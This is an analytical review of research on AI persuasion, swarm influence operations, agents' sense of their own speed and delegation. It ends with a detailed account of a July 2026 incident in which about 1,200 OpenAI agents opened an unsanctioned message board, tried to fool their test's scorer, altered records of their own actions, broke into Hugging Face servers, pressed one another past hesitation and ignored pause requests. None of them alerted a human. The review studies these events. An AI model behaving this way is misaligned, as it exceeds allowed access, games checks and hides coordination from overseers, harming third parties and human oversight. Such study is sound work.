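*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which language models tried to change people's political views. In total, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with 19 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The most recent version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points further than a control group. One month after conversations with an earlier version of GPT-4o, between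 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

Campaigns have long tried to tailor messages to the voter. The researchers did this in several ways, such as giving the model the participant's own explanation of their view or training it on personal details like age and party. They also gave each model one of eight instructions about how to persuade.

| What the researchers changed or compared | Extra persuasion, in points |
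|---|---|
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (estimated) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

No form of tailoring added more than one point. Models instructed to use facts were 27 percent more persuasive than models given the basic instruction. Two techniques from human campaigning, deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic conversation) and reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

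Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the newer GPT-4o used the facts instruction, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product and not the reason it persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, gives the clearest evidence about why AI does well. It compared AI with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters who returned were still 4.1 points behind.

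The researchers then made the AI write messages of human length at human speed. Before this change, debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words and begun in under a second. With the limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

To persuade people, the AI marshalled facts, as debaters train to do, but it did so faster than anyone can type. Groups of human persuaders who made more claims also persuaded more.

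The finding about facts is also less general than it first appeared. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The instruction to use facts cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and made little difference to the other three models in the same experiment. The paper also found that the models outperformed real campaign advertisements. On immigration, AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement.

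Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act, which is what someone seeking power needs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to get people in the UK to sign real petitions. Across the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The facts instruction was now the least effective of eight, at 16.2 points. Two techniques that canvassers would recognise did better. Asking people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and starting with small requests before larger ones added 20.6. A mixture of all the techniques did best, at 23.7 points.

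The differences between techniques were small, so this is modest evidence for the human playbook. But it suggests that a machine's advantage in volume matters less when the aim is to get people to act. The gains were also largest among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly mobilising sympathisers. Signing a petition is also easy, whereas an officer deciding whether to join a coup has far more to lose.

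Persuading that officer on the merits might make little difference anyway. Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed. An AI system could convince each of them that the government was corrupt, and they could all still stay in barracks, waiting to see what the others did. To start a coup, it would have to change what they expected one another to do.

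### Crowds of artificial people

Coordinated AI accounts could do this by making an opinion look more popular than it is. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) forecasts "swarms" of AI agents with lasting identities and memories. The agents would pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, and work across platforms with little human oversight. Thousands of them could join different communities and make it look as if there is a consensus. The researchers expect this to work because people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence.

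Hiring a crowd to applaud is an old human tactic with the same aim, but an AI system has the advantage of being able to run thousands of distinct characters who remember past conversations and can argue back. A visible crowd might also work more like a broadcast than private messages do, because everyone in a community can see that the others have seen it.

All of this is a forecast, and the best evidence on earlier operations is less alarming. In Russia's human-run campaign on Twitter in 2016, one percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. But if the problem was that most people never saw the posts, writing more of them won't necessarily help. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that exposure may matter more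 than skill, since few people outside a paid survey will spend 14 minutes discussing politics with a stranger.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) is a study of the risks in Africa that shares some authors with the forecast. It reported no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Effective swarms would be hard to detect, so this doesn't prove that none exist. The study does cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no measurable loss of credibility.

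On this view, mixed teams of people and AI would come first. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and AI would supply volume, translation and consistent characters. This division of labour by comparative advantage suggests that the human part of an influence campaign will be the last to be automated. Online campaigns also reach some populations less than others. Only about 36 percent of people in the Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most common source of news across the 38 countries in one survey. A false consensus online could still spread, because journalists and officials are among those most likely to see it and might mistake it for public opinion.

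### What would count against the view

Nearly every plan affects people eventually, so a defender of this view could claim any outcome as support. To be testable, the view has to make a prediction that could turn out false. One such prediction is that nobody can gain lasting control of an institution, with or without AI, unless many of the people in it cooperate. A clear counterexample would be a ministry or military base that kept working for a usurper after most of its staff had refused to cooperate.

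The order in which warning signs appear could provide evidence for or against this view. If an AI needs human cooperation to gain power, a serious attempt should leave traces among people, such as a bribe or an unexplained signature, before it succeeds. If investigators kept finding that an AI agent had achieved its goal before it approached anyone, that would count against the view.

Persuasion experiments could also weaken the view. So far, the methods that work are ones a debater or canvasser would recognise, though AI systems can use them faster than either could. If an AI system strongly influenced people with a technique that no experienced persuader could explain, that would show that history is an incomplete guide even when the targets are human.

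The view is weak for goals that don't require ruling anyone. An agent that wants more computing power can ask a manager to approve it, or it can break into a server and take it. The history of coups is little help in predicting the second choice, because coups depend on which side people expect others to join, and breaking into a server doesn't require anyone's support.

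## What models know about their own speed and their ability to work in parallel

An agent can plan around a machine advantage only if it knows it has one, and AI models have sometimes described themselves as people. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month in spring 2025. On March 31, according to The Decoder, it invented a business deal with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, which helped set up the shop. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. The next day it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

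OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Marks and colleagues report that it also described making mistakes while typing, such as miscopying a number that the screen had split over two lines. In a milder case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the human characters that a model learns in pretraining.

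A model that thinks it is a shopkeeper in a blazer might also plan to visit its customers one at a time. These were stray remarks in conversation, so they are weak evidence of what the models would do if they could actually choose their methods. Researchers can test self-knowledge more strictly by asking a model how long a job will take and then timing the model as it does the job.

### How long models expect their work to take

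*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) compared how long four models predicted they would take with how long they actually took on 68 tasks, ranging from a trivial program to a regex engine (software that finds patterns in text). Most tasks took the larger models between 1 and 90 seconds. The median ratio of predicted to actual time was 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. Two small open models usually predicted too little time, with median ratios of 0.78 for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 for OLMo3-7B, and their predictions had no reliable relationship with the actual times.

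Garikaparthi thinks the larger models were giving durations on a human scale. This is only partly convincing, because GPT-5's typical error leaves its estimates much closer to a machine's pace than to a person's. In one set of timings, the regex engine took about 13 seconds. An estimate six times too high, which is GPT-5's typical error, would still be under a minute and a half, while a programmer would need hours at the very least for the same task.

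The models also had to say which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 misleading pairs, the task with the harder label finished sooner. For example, a hard programming task took 9.4 seconds and a medium logic puzzle took 10.1. GPT-5 was right on 2 of the 11, a score that random guessing would match or fall below only about 3 percent of the time. It seems to have judged duration by difficulty. The other three models got five or six right, about what guessing would give. But four of the pairs differed by less than a second, and mistakes that small would rarely affect a plan.

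A model has little evidence about its own speed. An ordinary prompt contains no information about how fast the model's hardware is, and some companies sell the same model at several speeds.

Longer jobs are more relevant to an agent's plans. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) used 222 tasks from 18 existing tests, including programming, web research and control of a desktop computer. Each agent gave a forecast, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

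| | Forecasts that were too high | Average overestimate | Typical error in either direction | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 times | 3.8 times | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 times | 2.9 times | 10 minutes |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 13 minutes |

Fable 5.1's forecasts were only slightly too long on average, but a single forecast was typically wrong by a factor of 2.6. The typical error is larger because high and low forecasts cancel out in the average, where a forecast of twice the true time offsets one of half the true time. People, by contrast, tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

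Task length could account for much of the difference between the two papers' factors of 6.1 and 1.3, so they don't show that models improved by that much within a few months. Garikaparthi mostly timed single replies lasting seconds, while Ofengenden and Andriushchenko timed agents that used tools for minutes or hours. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that forecasts were more accurate on longer tasks. The ratio can also improve when the model has no better information about its own speed. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times because the extra reasoning made the work slower.

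An average forecast can also be accurate by chance. In another preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had two older models rebuild programs from scratch. Both tended to forecast about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Claude Opus 4.8's forecasts averaged 99 minutes, close to its average time of 85 minutes, but GPT-5.5 forecast an average of 72 minutes and took 17.5. The three newer agents' forecasts were better in this respect because they rose roughly in proportion to the time each task took.

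None of these agents seems to have a sense of time without a clock. When the researchers asked Sol how long a finished job had taken, its typical error was 7 percent if its record of the job contained timestamps and similar clues. Without those clues, it was off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable 5.1 and Astra by about 2.6. Most agents can read a clock, which makes this less of a problem. An agent with a hundred similar letters to write can time the first one and multiply by a hundred.

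### Faster than people, by an uncertain amount

To choose between human and machine methods, an agent needs to know its speed relative to a person's more than how many minutes a job will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether models can make this comparison in 4,100 short sessions with Fable 5 and Sol, varying whether the question was about "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5 estimated that the human would take about four times as long as itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long. Small changes of wording, such as "finish" for "complete", shifted the answers by only about 10 percent.

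The models expected to be no faster than a person on short tasks and about ten times faster on long ones. In an extreme case, Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast system for running programs in the language Lua, would take it 480 minutes and a person 240,000, about two years of full-time work. Both models expected human experts to be better at operating a desktop with a mouse and windows, so they weren't assuming that machines are always faster.

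Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the estimates may be too high or too low. As a rough comparison, the office agents that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 were about 8.5 times as fast as people. The expectation of no speed advantage on short tasks looks clearly too low for writing, since a model can produce a page in seconds.

When the models explained their estimates for a person, they occasionally named the programmer who first did the job. They explained their estimates for themselves by listing the technical steps, and never mentioned being AI. A model can therefore give a shorter time for itself without reasoning about why it is fast, and it may not consider its speed unless asked.

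### Agents that worked alone when they had helpers

An agent's ability to hand work to many helpers at once probably matters more to its strategy than the speed of a single copy. The best-documented case of agents failing to use this ability comes from *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its developers used rewards to train a lead agent that could create helpers. They had to guard against what they call serial collapse, in which the lead agent settles into doing everything itself. Kimi's website calls this "a common failure mode".

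The developers added two bonuses to the ordinary reward for a good result:

reward = quality of the result + λ₁ × (bonus for starting helpers) + λ₂ × (share of helpers that finish)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ (lambda) set how much each bonus counts. The first bonus encourages the lead agent to try delegating. The second discourages it from cheating by starting many helpers without giving them useful work. Both weights shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the result counts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that this stops the lead agent from collecting bonuses for pointless helpers.

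The developers also changed how they counted time. For each stage of a job, they added the lead agent's steps to those of the slowest helper and ignored the other helpers. Suppose a job takes one agent 60 steps. If the lead agent spends one step dividing it among three helpers who need 50, 5 and 5 steps, the job counts as 51 steps. If each helper needs 20, it counts as 21. Extra helpers lower the count only if they shorten the longest piece of work. Many of the training tasks were also too big for one agent to finish within its limits, though the instructions never told the lead agent to delegate.

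During training, Kimi K2.5's lead agent came to use more helpers at once, and its accuracy rose too. With helpers, the model scored 78.4 percent on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6 percent alone. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many separate facts, its score rose from 72.7 to 79.0 percent, and it reached a given level of performance 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Some of the improvement in scores may come from a group of agents doing more work in total.

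Serial collapse is poor evidence that models are stuck with human plans. Delegating is one of the oldest human methods, so a model that worked alone when it had helpers would not be following the histories of power it has read. The developers attribute the collapse to training. Feedback on delegated work is slow and unclear, because the final answer, right or wrong, doesn't show which helpers did well. If a lead agent delegates badly at first, it scores better working alone, and ordinary training then reinforces that.

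This explanation is a problem for the simplest version of the view that reward training moves models away from human plans. Rewarding only results could leave an agent with the slower method until the developers added bonuses for trying the faster one. But they did add the bonuses, and they had a strong commercial reason to, since customers want quick answers. They didn't publish how often agents ended up working alone or how the same training would have gone without the bonuses, and *Orchestration Traces* points out that outsiders can't reproduce the method from what is public.

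Later results suggest that starting helpers is now the easier part of working in parallel. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as lead agents on eight kinds of task. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. GPT-5.4 had the highest average accuracy, at 50.5 percent, compared with 32.8 percent for Kimi K2.5. Combining the helpers' work into one answer was generally the weakest step. The test doesn't show whether a model would choose to delegate, because the rules barred lead agents from doing the tasks themselves.

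Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found a little evidence on that choice by accident. In one part of their study, they ran Astra in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, and asked it to work for a set time. Their instruction about time didn't mention helpers, but 12 of the 44 runs on agent tasks failed one of the study's checks because Astra had used them. At least one current model sometimes uses helpers when the task is about something else, though Claude Code's built-in instructions may have encouraged it. Nobody recorded whether using helpers was a good idea.

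### What copies gain by working together

Running more copies helps with some jobs much more than others. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, distinguish between searching for something that any copy could find and combining information that the copies hold separately. If each of N copies searches independently and has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

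With p = 0.2, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is 59 percent for four copies and 97 percent for sixteen, and the copies don't need to communicate. For the second kind of job, one copy has to receive a message from each of the others. If each message gets through and is understood with probability q, the chance that this copy receives and understands them all is q^(N − 1). With q = 0.9, that is 73 percent for four copies and 21 percent for sixteen. Searching for a weak password is the first kind of job, while working out from a thousand private conversations which officers would support a coup is closer to the second.

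Jha and colleagues trained small models in groups of four identical copies. They assigned no leader or roles. The instructions gave general advice about collaborating, but each copy decided when to send or read messages. Every copy received the same reward, based on whether the team succeeded. In one task, the copies looked for the exit in a branching maze that could have 391 rooms. Copies with similar habits tend to search the same corridors, which wastes most of the benefit of having several. After training, copies that could communicate repeated nearly 50 percent less work. They beat the same number of independently trained agents by up to 9.4 percentage points.

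In the other task, each copy held one number and the team had to sort them all. With eight copies, twice as many as in training, the teams solved more than 25 times as many problems as the best alternative method. But when the researchers rewarded each copy only for its own success, the copies cooperated less well, because sharing information took effort and helped only the others. Even identical copies had to learn to work as a team, which they did through a shared reward. The models were tiny by current standards, so larger ones may need less training to cooperate.

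Developers can also arrange the cooperation. Jha and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes proof, which thousands of agents worked on at once. Agents may also find ways to cooperate that nobody set up. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that used public wikis to share information between runs. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

### When a wrong clock changes the plan

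An agent that misjudges its speed will schedule badly, but it may still choose the right method. If it compares two methods that it would carry out itself, and overestimates both times by the same factor, it still ranks the faster one first. For example, an agent that expects its work to take three times as long as it really does will estimate 30 minutes for a 10-minute method and 180 minutes for a 60-minute one.

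The error matters when the agent compares its own time with something it judges correctly, such as a deadline or a person's working time. The agent wrongly gives up on a job when the deadline leaves enough time to finish it, but less time than the agent thinks it needs. If it overestimates a 20-minute job by a factor of 3, it gives up when the deadline is between 20 and 60 minutes away. With Fable 5.1's average factor of 1.3, that range is only 20 to 26 minutes. The same error could lead the agent to hand the job to a slower person, though this should be uncommon on long jobs, where models expect people to be much slower.

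Overestimating how long a job will take can even push an agent to overuse a machine method, splitting work among copies of itself. Say that a job takes 4 minutes alone and that setting up ten copies takes 5. Working alone is quicker, since even a perfect split would take 5.4 minutes in total. But an agent that thinks the job takes 12 minutes alone expects to finish in 6.2 with the copies, so it starts them.

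In practice, b varies from task to task. Estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8 in either direction, so an agent could easily misjudge which of two methods of similar speed is faster. But having a thousand copies write to officials is usually much faster than writing to them one at a time, so if an agent overlooks that method, inaccurate time estimates are unlikely to be the reason.

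These studies used tasks such as programming, web searches, exam questions and mazes, and none tested political plans. An agent that readily starts helper agents for a web search might still approach a parliament as a human lobbyist would, because what it has read about parliaments often describes lobbying.

### An experiment with a vote and a deadline

Researchers could use a harmless vote to test whether an agent's knowledge of its own speed affects its choice of political method. For example, 300 AI characters in a simulated housing cooperative could vote on whether to build a bicycle shed, with the agent given an hour to win a majority. Ten of the members lead informal groups of neighbours. The agent can follow the human playbook by writing to these ten and asking them to bring their groups along. It can also write to all 300 members, and it has a tool for starting up to 30 copies of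 itself. Each message takes ten seconds.

An agent working alone could write to everyone in 50 minutes, just within the hour. If it overestimates the time threefold, it will expect the job to take 150 minutes, so it would probably drop the idea and turn to the leaders, as in the human playbook. The error would be harmless if the agent thought of using copies of itself. Thirty copies could write all 300 messages in 100 seconds, and even with the same overestimate, the agent would expect that to take only five minutes.

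As in the test with 500 suppliers, the better method would vary between runs, and the agent would have permission to use either. The members would follow their group leaders in half of the runs and make up their own minds in the other half. The agent could use records of earlier votes to find out which kind of cooperative it was dealing with.

Researchers would then randomly assign each run one of four briefings. One would add nothing, another would give the agent's measured speed, a third would point out that copies could share the writing, and the last would include both facts. Every run would have the same tools. Garikaparthi tried something similar by telling GPT-5 how wrong its time estimate had been on one task. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on earlier tasks to 2.3 times on later ones, but the tasks were different, so the feedback may not have caused the drop. Random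 assignment avoids this problem. The researchers should also ask for time forecasts in separate sessions, because the question could remind an agent that it is fast.

The informative runs are those in which the agent writes only to the leaders even though members make up their own minds. If agents do this less often once they know their speed, their mistaken sense of it had been hurting their strategy. If only the reminder about copies helps, they had made the planner's mistake. If neither helps, the human pattern may have a stronger influence on them, or they may have misread the voting records. Their written reasoning and a few follow-up questions could help tell these two explanations apart.

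As a further check, the researchers could slow the model down until each message took a minute. The agent would then need five hours to write to everyone by itself, so it should stop trying if it plans around its real speed. The researchers could also replace the AI characters with paid volunteers, who would react more like real voters but would keep the agent waiting for much of its hour.

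## What OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and began to cooperate. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had given them helpers, and their task involved no voters, officials or soldiers. Their conduct is therefore evidence of what methods AI agents choose when their task isn't human politics, and of how much they still organise themselves as humans do.

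METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out the same day and covers more of the models' training.

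### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure everything the models could do. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the flaw didn't allow an attack. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs have this problem.

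OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents starting on July 7. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service that the agents shared for installing software. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used the service as an unsanctioned message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed METR's count of the agents. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

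Within hours, the agents could work out the correct flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned them a pass, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether they had used the intended flaw. But the agents had read the public paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check. They spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and even tried to alter the records of their own actions, but by July 13 they had found no general way to do it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scoring worked. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

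This serious error doesn't count as the planner's mistake. The agents passed over the simple plan because they had a false belief about the test, and nothing suggests that a human pattern kept them from noticing the plan.

### Asking people for access, then breaking in

Although the task wasn't political, people controlled some of what the agents were trying to get. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Agents then began requesting access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, and others went unanswered. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that let it take data directly from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others soon used the same method.

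The agents tried asking, and mostly stopped once they had a method that needed nobody's approval. We would expect this from a planner that uses people only when it has to. But it is weak evidence that AI agents generally prefer hacking to persuasion, because the test called for hacking. An agent that has spent two days looking for software flaws will probably look for another when it meets an obstacle.

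One agent became able to send email and considered politely asking a dataset's owner for access. It posted the idea on the message board and asked for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent complied.

The agents refused to send a polite email even while they were breaking into a company's servers. In Carlsmith's terms, this was an inhibition. They had thought of the human method, but an observer who saw only that no email went out might have concluded that they hadn't. The case is unusual, since METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but that ethical concerns rarely changed what they did.

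### Conduct familiar from human organisations

Much of what happened on the board would look normal in a large engineering project. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder but the capacity to do much more work before its run ended. It became the main coordinator, reasoning that it should delegate work and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

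The agents also made rules about shared property. One team had prepared a file that only its "owner" was allowed to write. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond, a teammate with a spare copy weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

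In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead. Asking for objections is a human procedure, but a human committee would allow more time, and the deadline was too short even for agents to respond.

Some of the agents' research required experiments that were likely to end an agent's run or ruin its task. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. When one volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote in its reasoning that its gut was against the idea, then decided to go ahead.

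OpenAI also describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Pressure and claims of authority are old tactics for controlling people, and here agents used them on other agents. Defenders should therefore protect a company's AI agents from these tactics, as well as its staff.

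The agents also came into conflict, overwriting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. When one agent found that someone had changed a shared file despite its order to hold, it suspected a "reckless or malign" agent. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had sent them. At least 19 agents published keys for this. One agent then did what people often do and acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

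Despite the assignments and vetoes, most agents used the board mainly to share notes. METR classified about 37,400 messages as sharing information or ideas and about 3,800 as coordination. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### Conduct that people would find hard to match

Some agents teamed up with other agents that had the same task, calling them their "exact duplicates". The agent that founded the board did something similar when it handed its notes to the agent that became coordinator. A departing human manager can also leave notes, but not to a successor with the same abilities, the same assignment and much the same way of thinking.

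METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense alone, and suggests that this was because the agents were the same or similar models doing similar work. This fits Greenblatt's guess that copies with a shared background would coordinate better than people. The Diplomacy program DORA also cooperated well with copies of itself. The agents worked with outsiders more easily than DORA did, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the board.

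How quickly the agents changed projects is even harder for people to match. On July 11, after an agent reproduced the flaw in Hugging Face's systems and posted its method, hundreds left their projects to join the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent joined in. By that afternoon, about 60 percent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. A company that tried to move 500 employees to a new project in a day would meet objections from employees who believed in the old one.

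Most of the attackers don't seem to have joined because they were ordered to. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, but if the labels are roughly right, most of the attackers didn't need a recruiter. Copies of one model with the same goal may draw the same conclusion when they read the same message.

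That is also a weakness, because they can all be wrong together. Many of the agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and it produced little useful information about the scoring. One agent said it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The officers in Singh's study of coups similarly backed whichever side they expected the others to back. But an officer who ends up on the losing side may go to prison, while an agent that stayed out of the attack had nothing to fear from the other agents.

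Agents also gave up their own runs for information that only other agents could use. An agent stops working when it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scorer treats that answer. Agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped, which let the others learn things that no agent could have found out alone. Another experiment, meant to restart an agent's system, seems to have permanently shut down the agent that volunteered for it. Within minutes, other agents warned everyone not to repeat it.

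People also sacrifice themselves for groups, and they give up far more than these agents did. An agent's run was going to end within days anyway, and many volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. Agents with more to lose were sometimes less generous. The agent that first proposed learning from the scorer this way had an experiment ready, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it decided the experiment put too much of its score at risk.

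The most important difference for a threat model may be that nobody informed on the group. Human plotters keep their circle small because they fear informers, but this group grew to about 1,200 agents, and METR found no case of an agent alerting a human. It found only between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some of these thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw nobody to report to, so an easy way to raise the alarm might have changed the result. Some agents refused to take part in the attack, but they didn't alert a human either. One announced its refusal on the message board, and OpenAI says that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

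OpenAI also had records of what the agents did and thought, which governments facing a plot usually lack. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses on agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That monitoring wasn't running on these tests. Analysts looking for a large conspiracy among AI agents should therefore read the agents' records rather than count on a member to leak it.

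### Human writing, training or the task

The agents may have learned this familiar conduct from human writing. They wrote about owners, deadlines and vetoes, as people on a project do, and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", as AI systems in science fiction might. But these words come more from engineering teams than from histories of power. Some of the customs also had practical causes. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, because the main list of messages had grown too long to use. Any large group that shares a list will have that problem, whatever its members have read.

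OpenAI puts more weight on training. It trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to unofficial channels. In the first known message, on May 12, an agent in training asked whether any other agent had a file it needed. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model, although the overall rate stayed about the same. Training also sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by exploring systems they weren't supposed to access.

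This would be an example of reward favouring unusual plans. Kimi K2.5's developers had to add a reward bonus to stop their agent from working alone, whereas some of OpenAI's agents looked for partners even when they had no official way to contact any. The research model may also have learned to do this directly, since OpenAI trained it while an earlier message board existed. But OpenAI looked for these patterns after the fact and reports no comparison with a model that had never trained on group work, so its explanation is plausible but not established.

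The task also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part. Agents apparently looked for help mostly when they were stuck and had time to keep trying.

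The models' surroundings also made a large difference. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. Anyone who attributes the behaviour only to human text or to training would have to explain this effect.

These explanations are compatible. The impossible tasks best explain when the agents looked for help, and training is the most likely reason they turned to one another. Human writing probably supplied much of their vocabulary and some of their procedures. OpenAI could separate the causes better by training two versions of a model, one with group work and one without, and giving both the same impossible tasks in a sealed system. If both versions created message boards equally often, group training would not be the main cause. Outsiders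 can't study the original model because OpenAI has locked it away since the incident.

### Warning signs that people saw

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the cooperation before July 8. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages through a shared service. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI's repair happened to erase the messages. The company restarted its tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board a day later.

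The security officer at the pensions agency would have put signs like these on the list based on access, speed and copies. People saw them and still didn't recognise the danger. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding didn't see the significance of the message board. A hacking test produces a lot of strange activity, so a harmless explanation was always available, as it was for the officer's fifty unexplained copies.

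OpenAI now warns other organisations against the analyst's mistake, telling them to stop assuming that attackers have the limited attention and coordination of individual people. But the quarrels on the board suggest that a group of agents has limits of its own. Hugging Face's team, quoted by Willison (2026), made the narrower point that a human attacker could have used the same weaknesses, but the agents tried more routes and replaced failed ones faster.

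### The German wiki in May and June 2026

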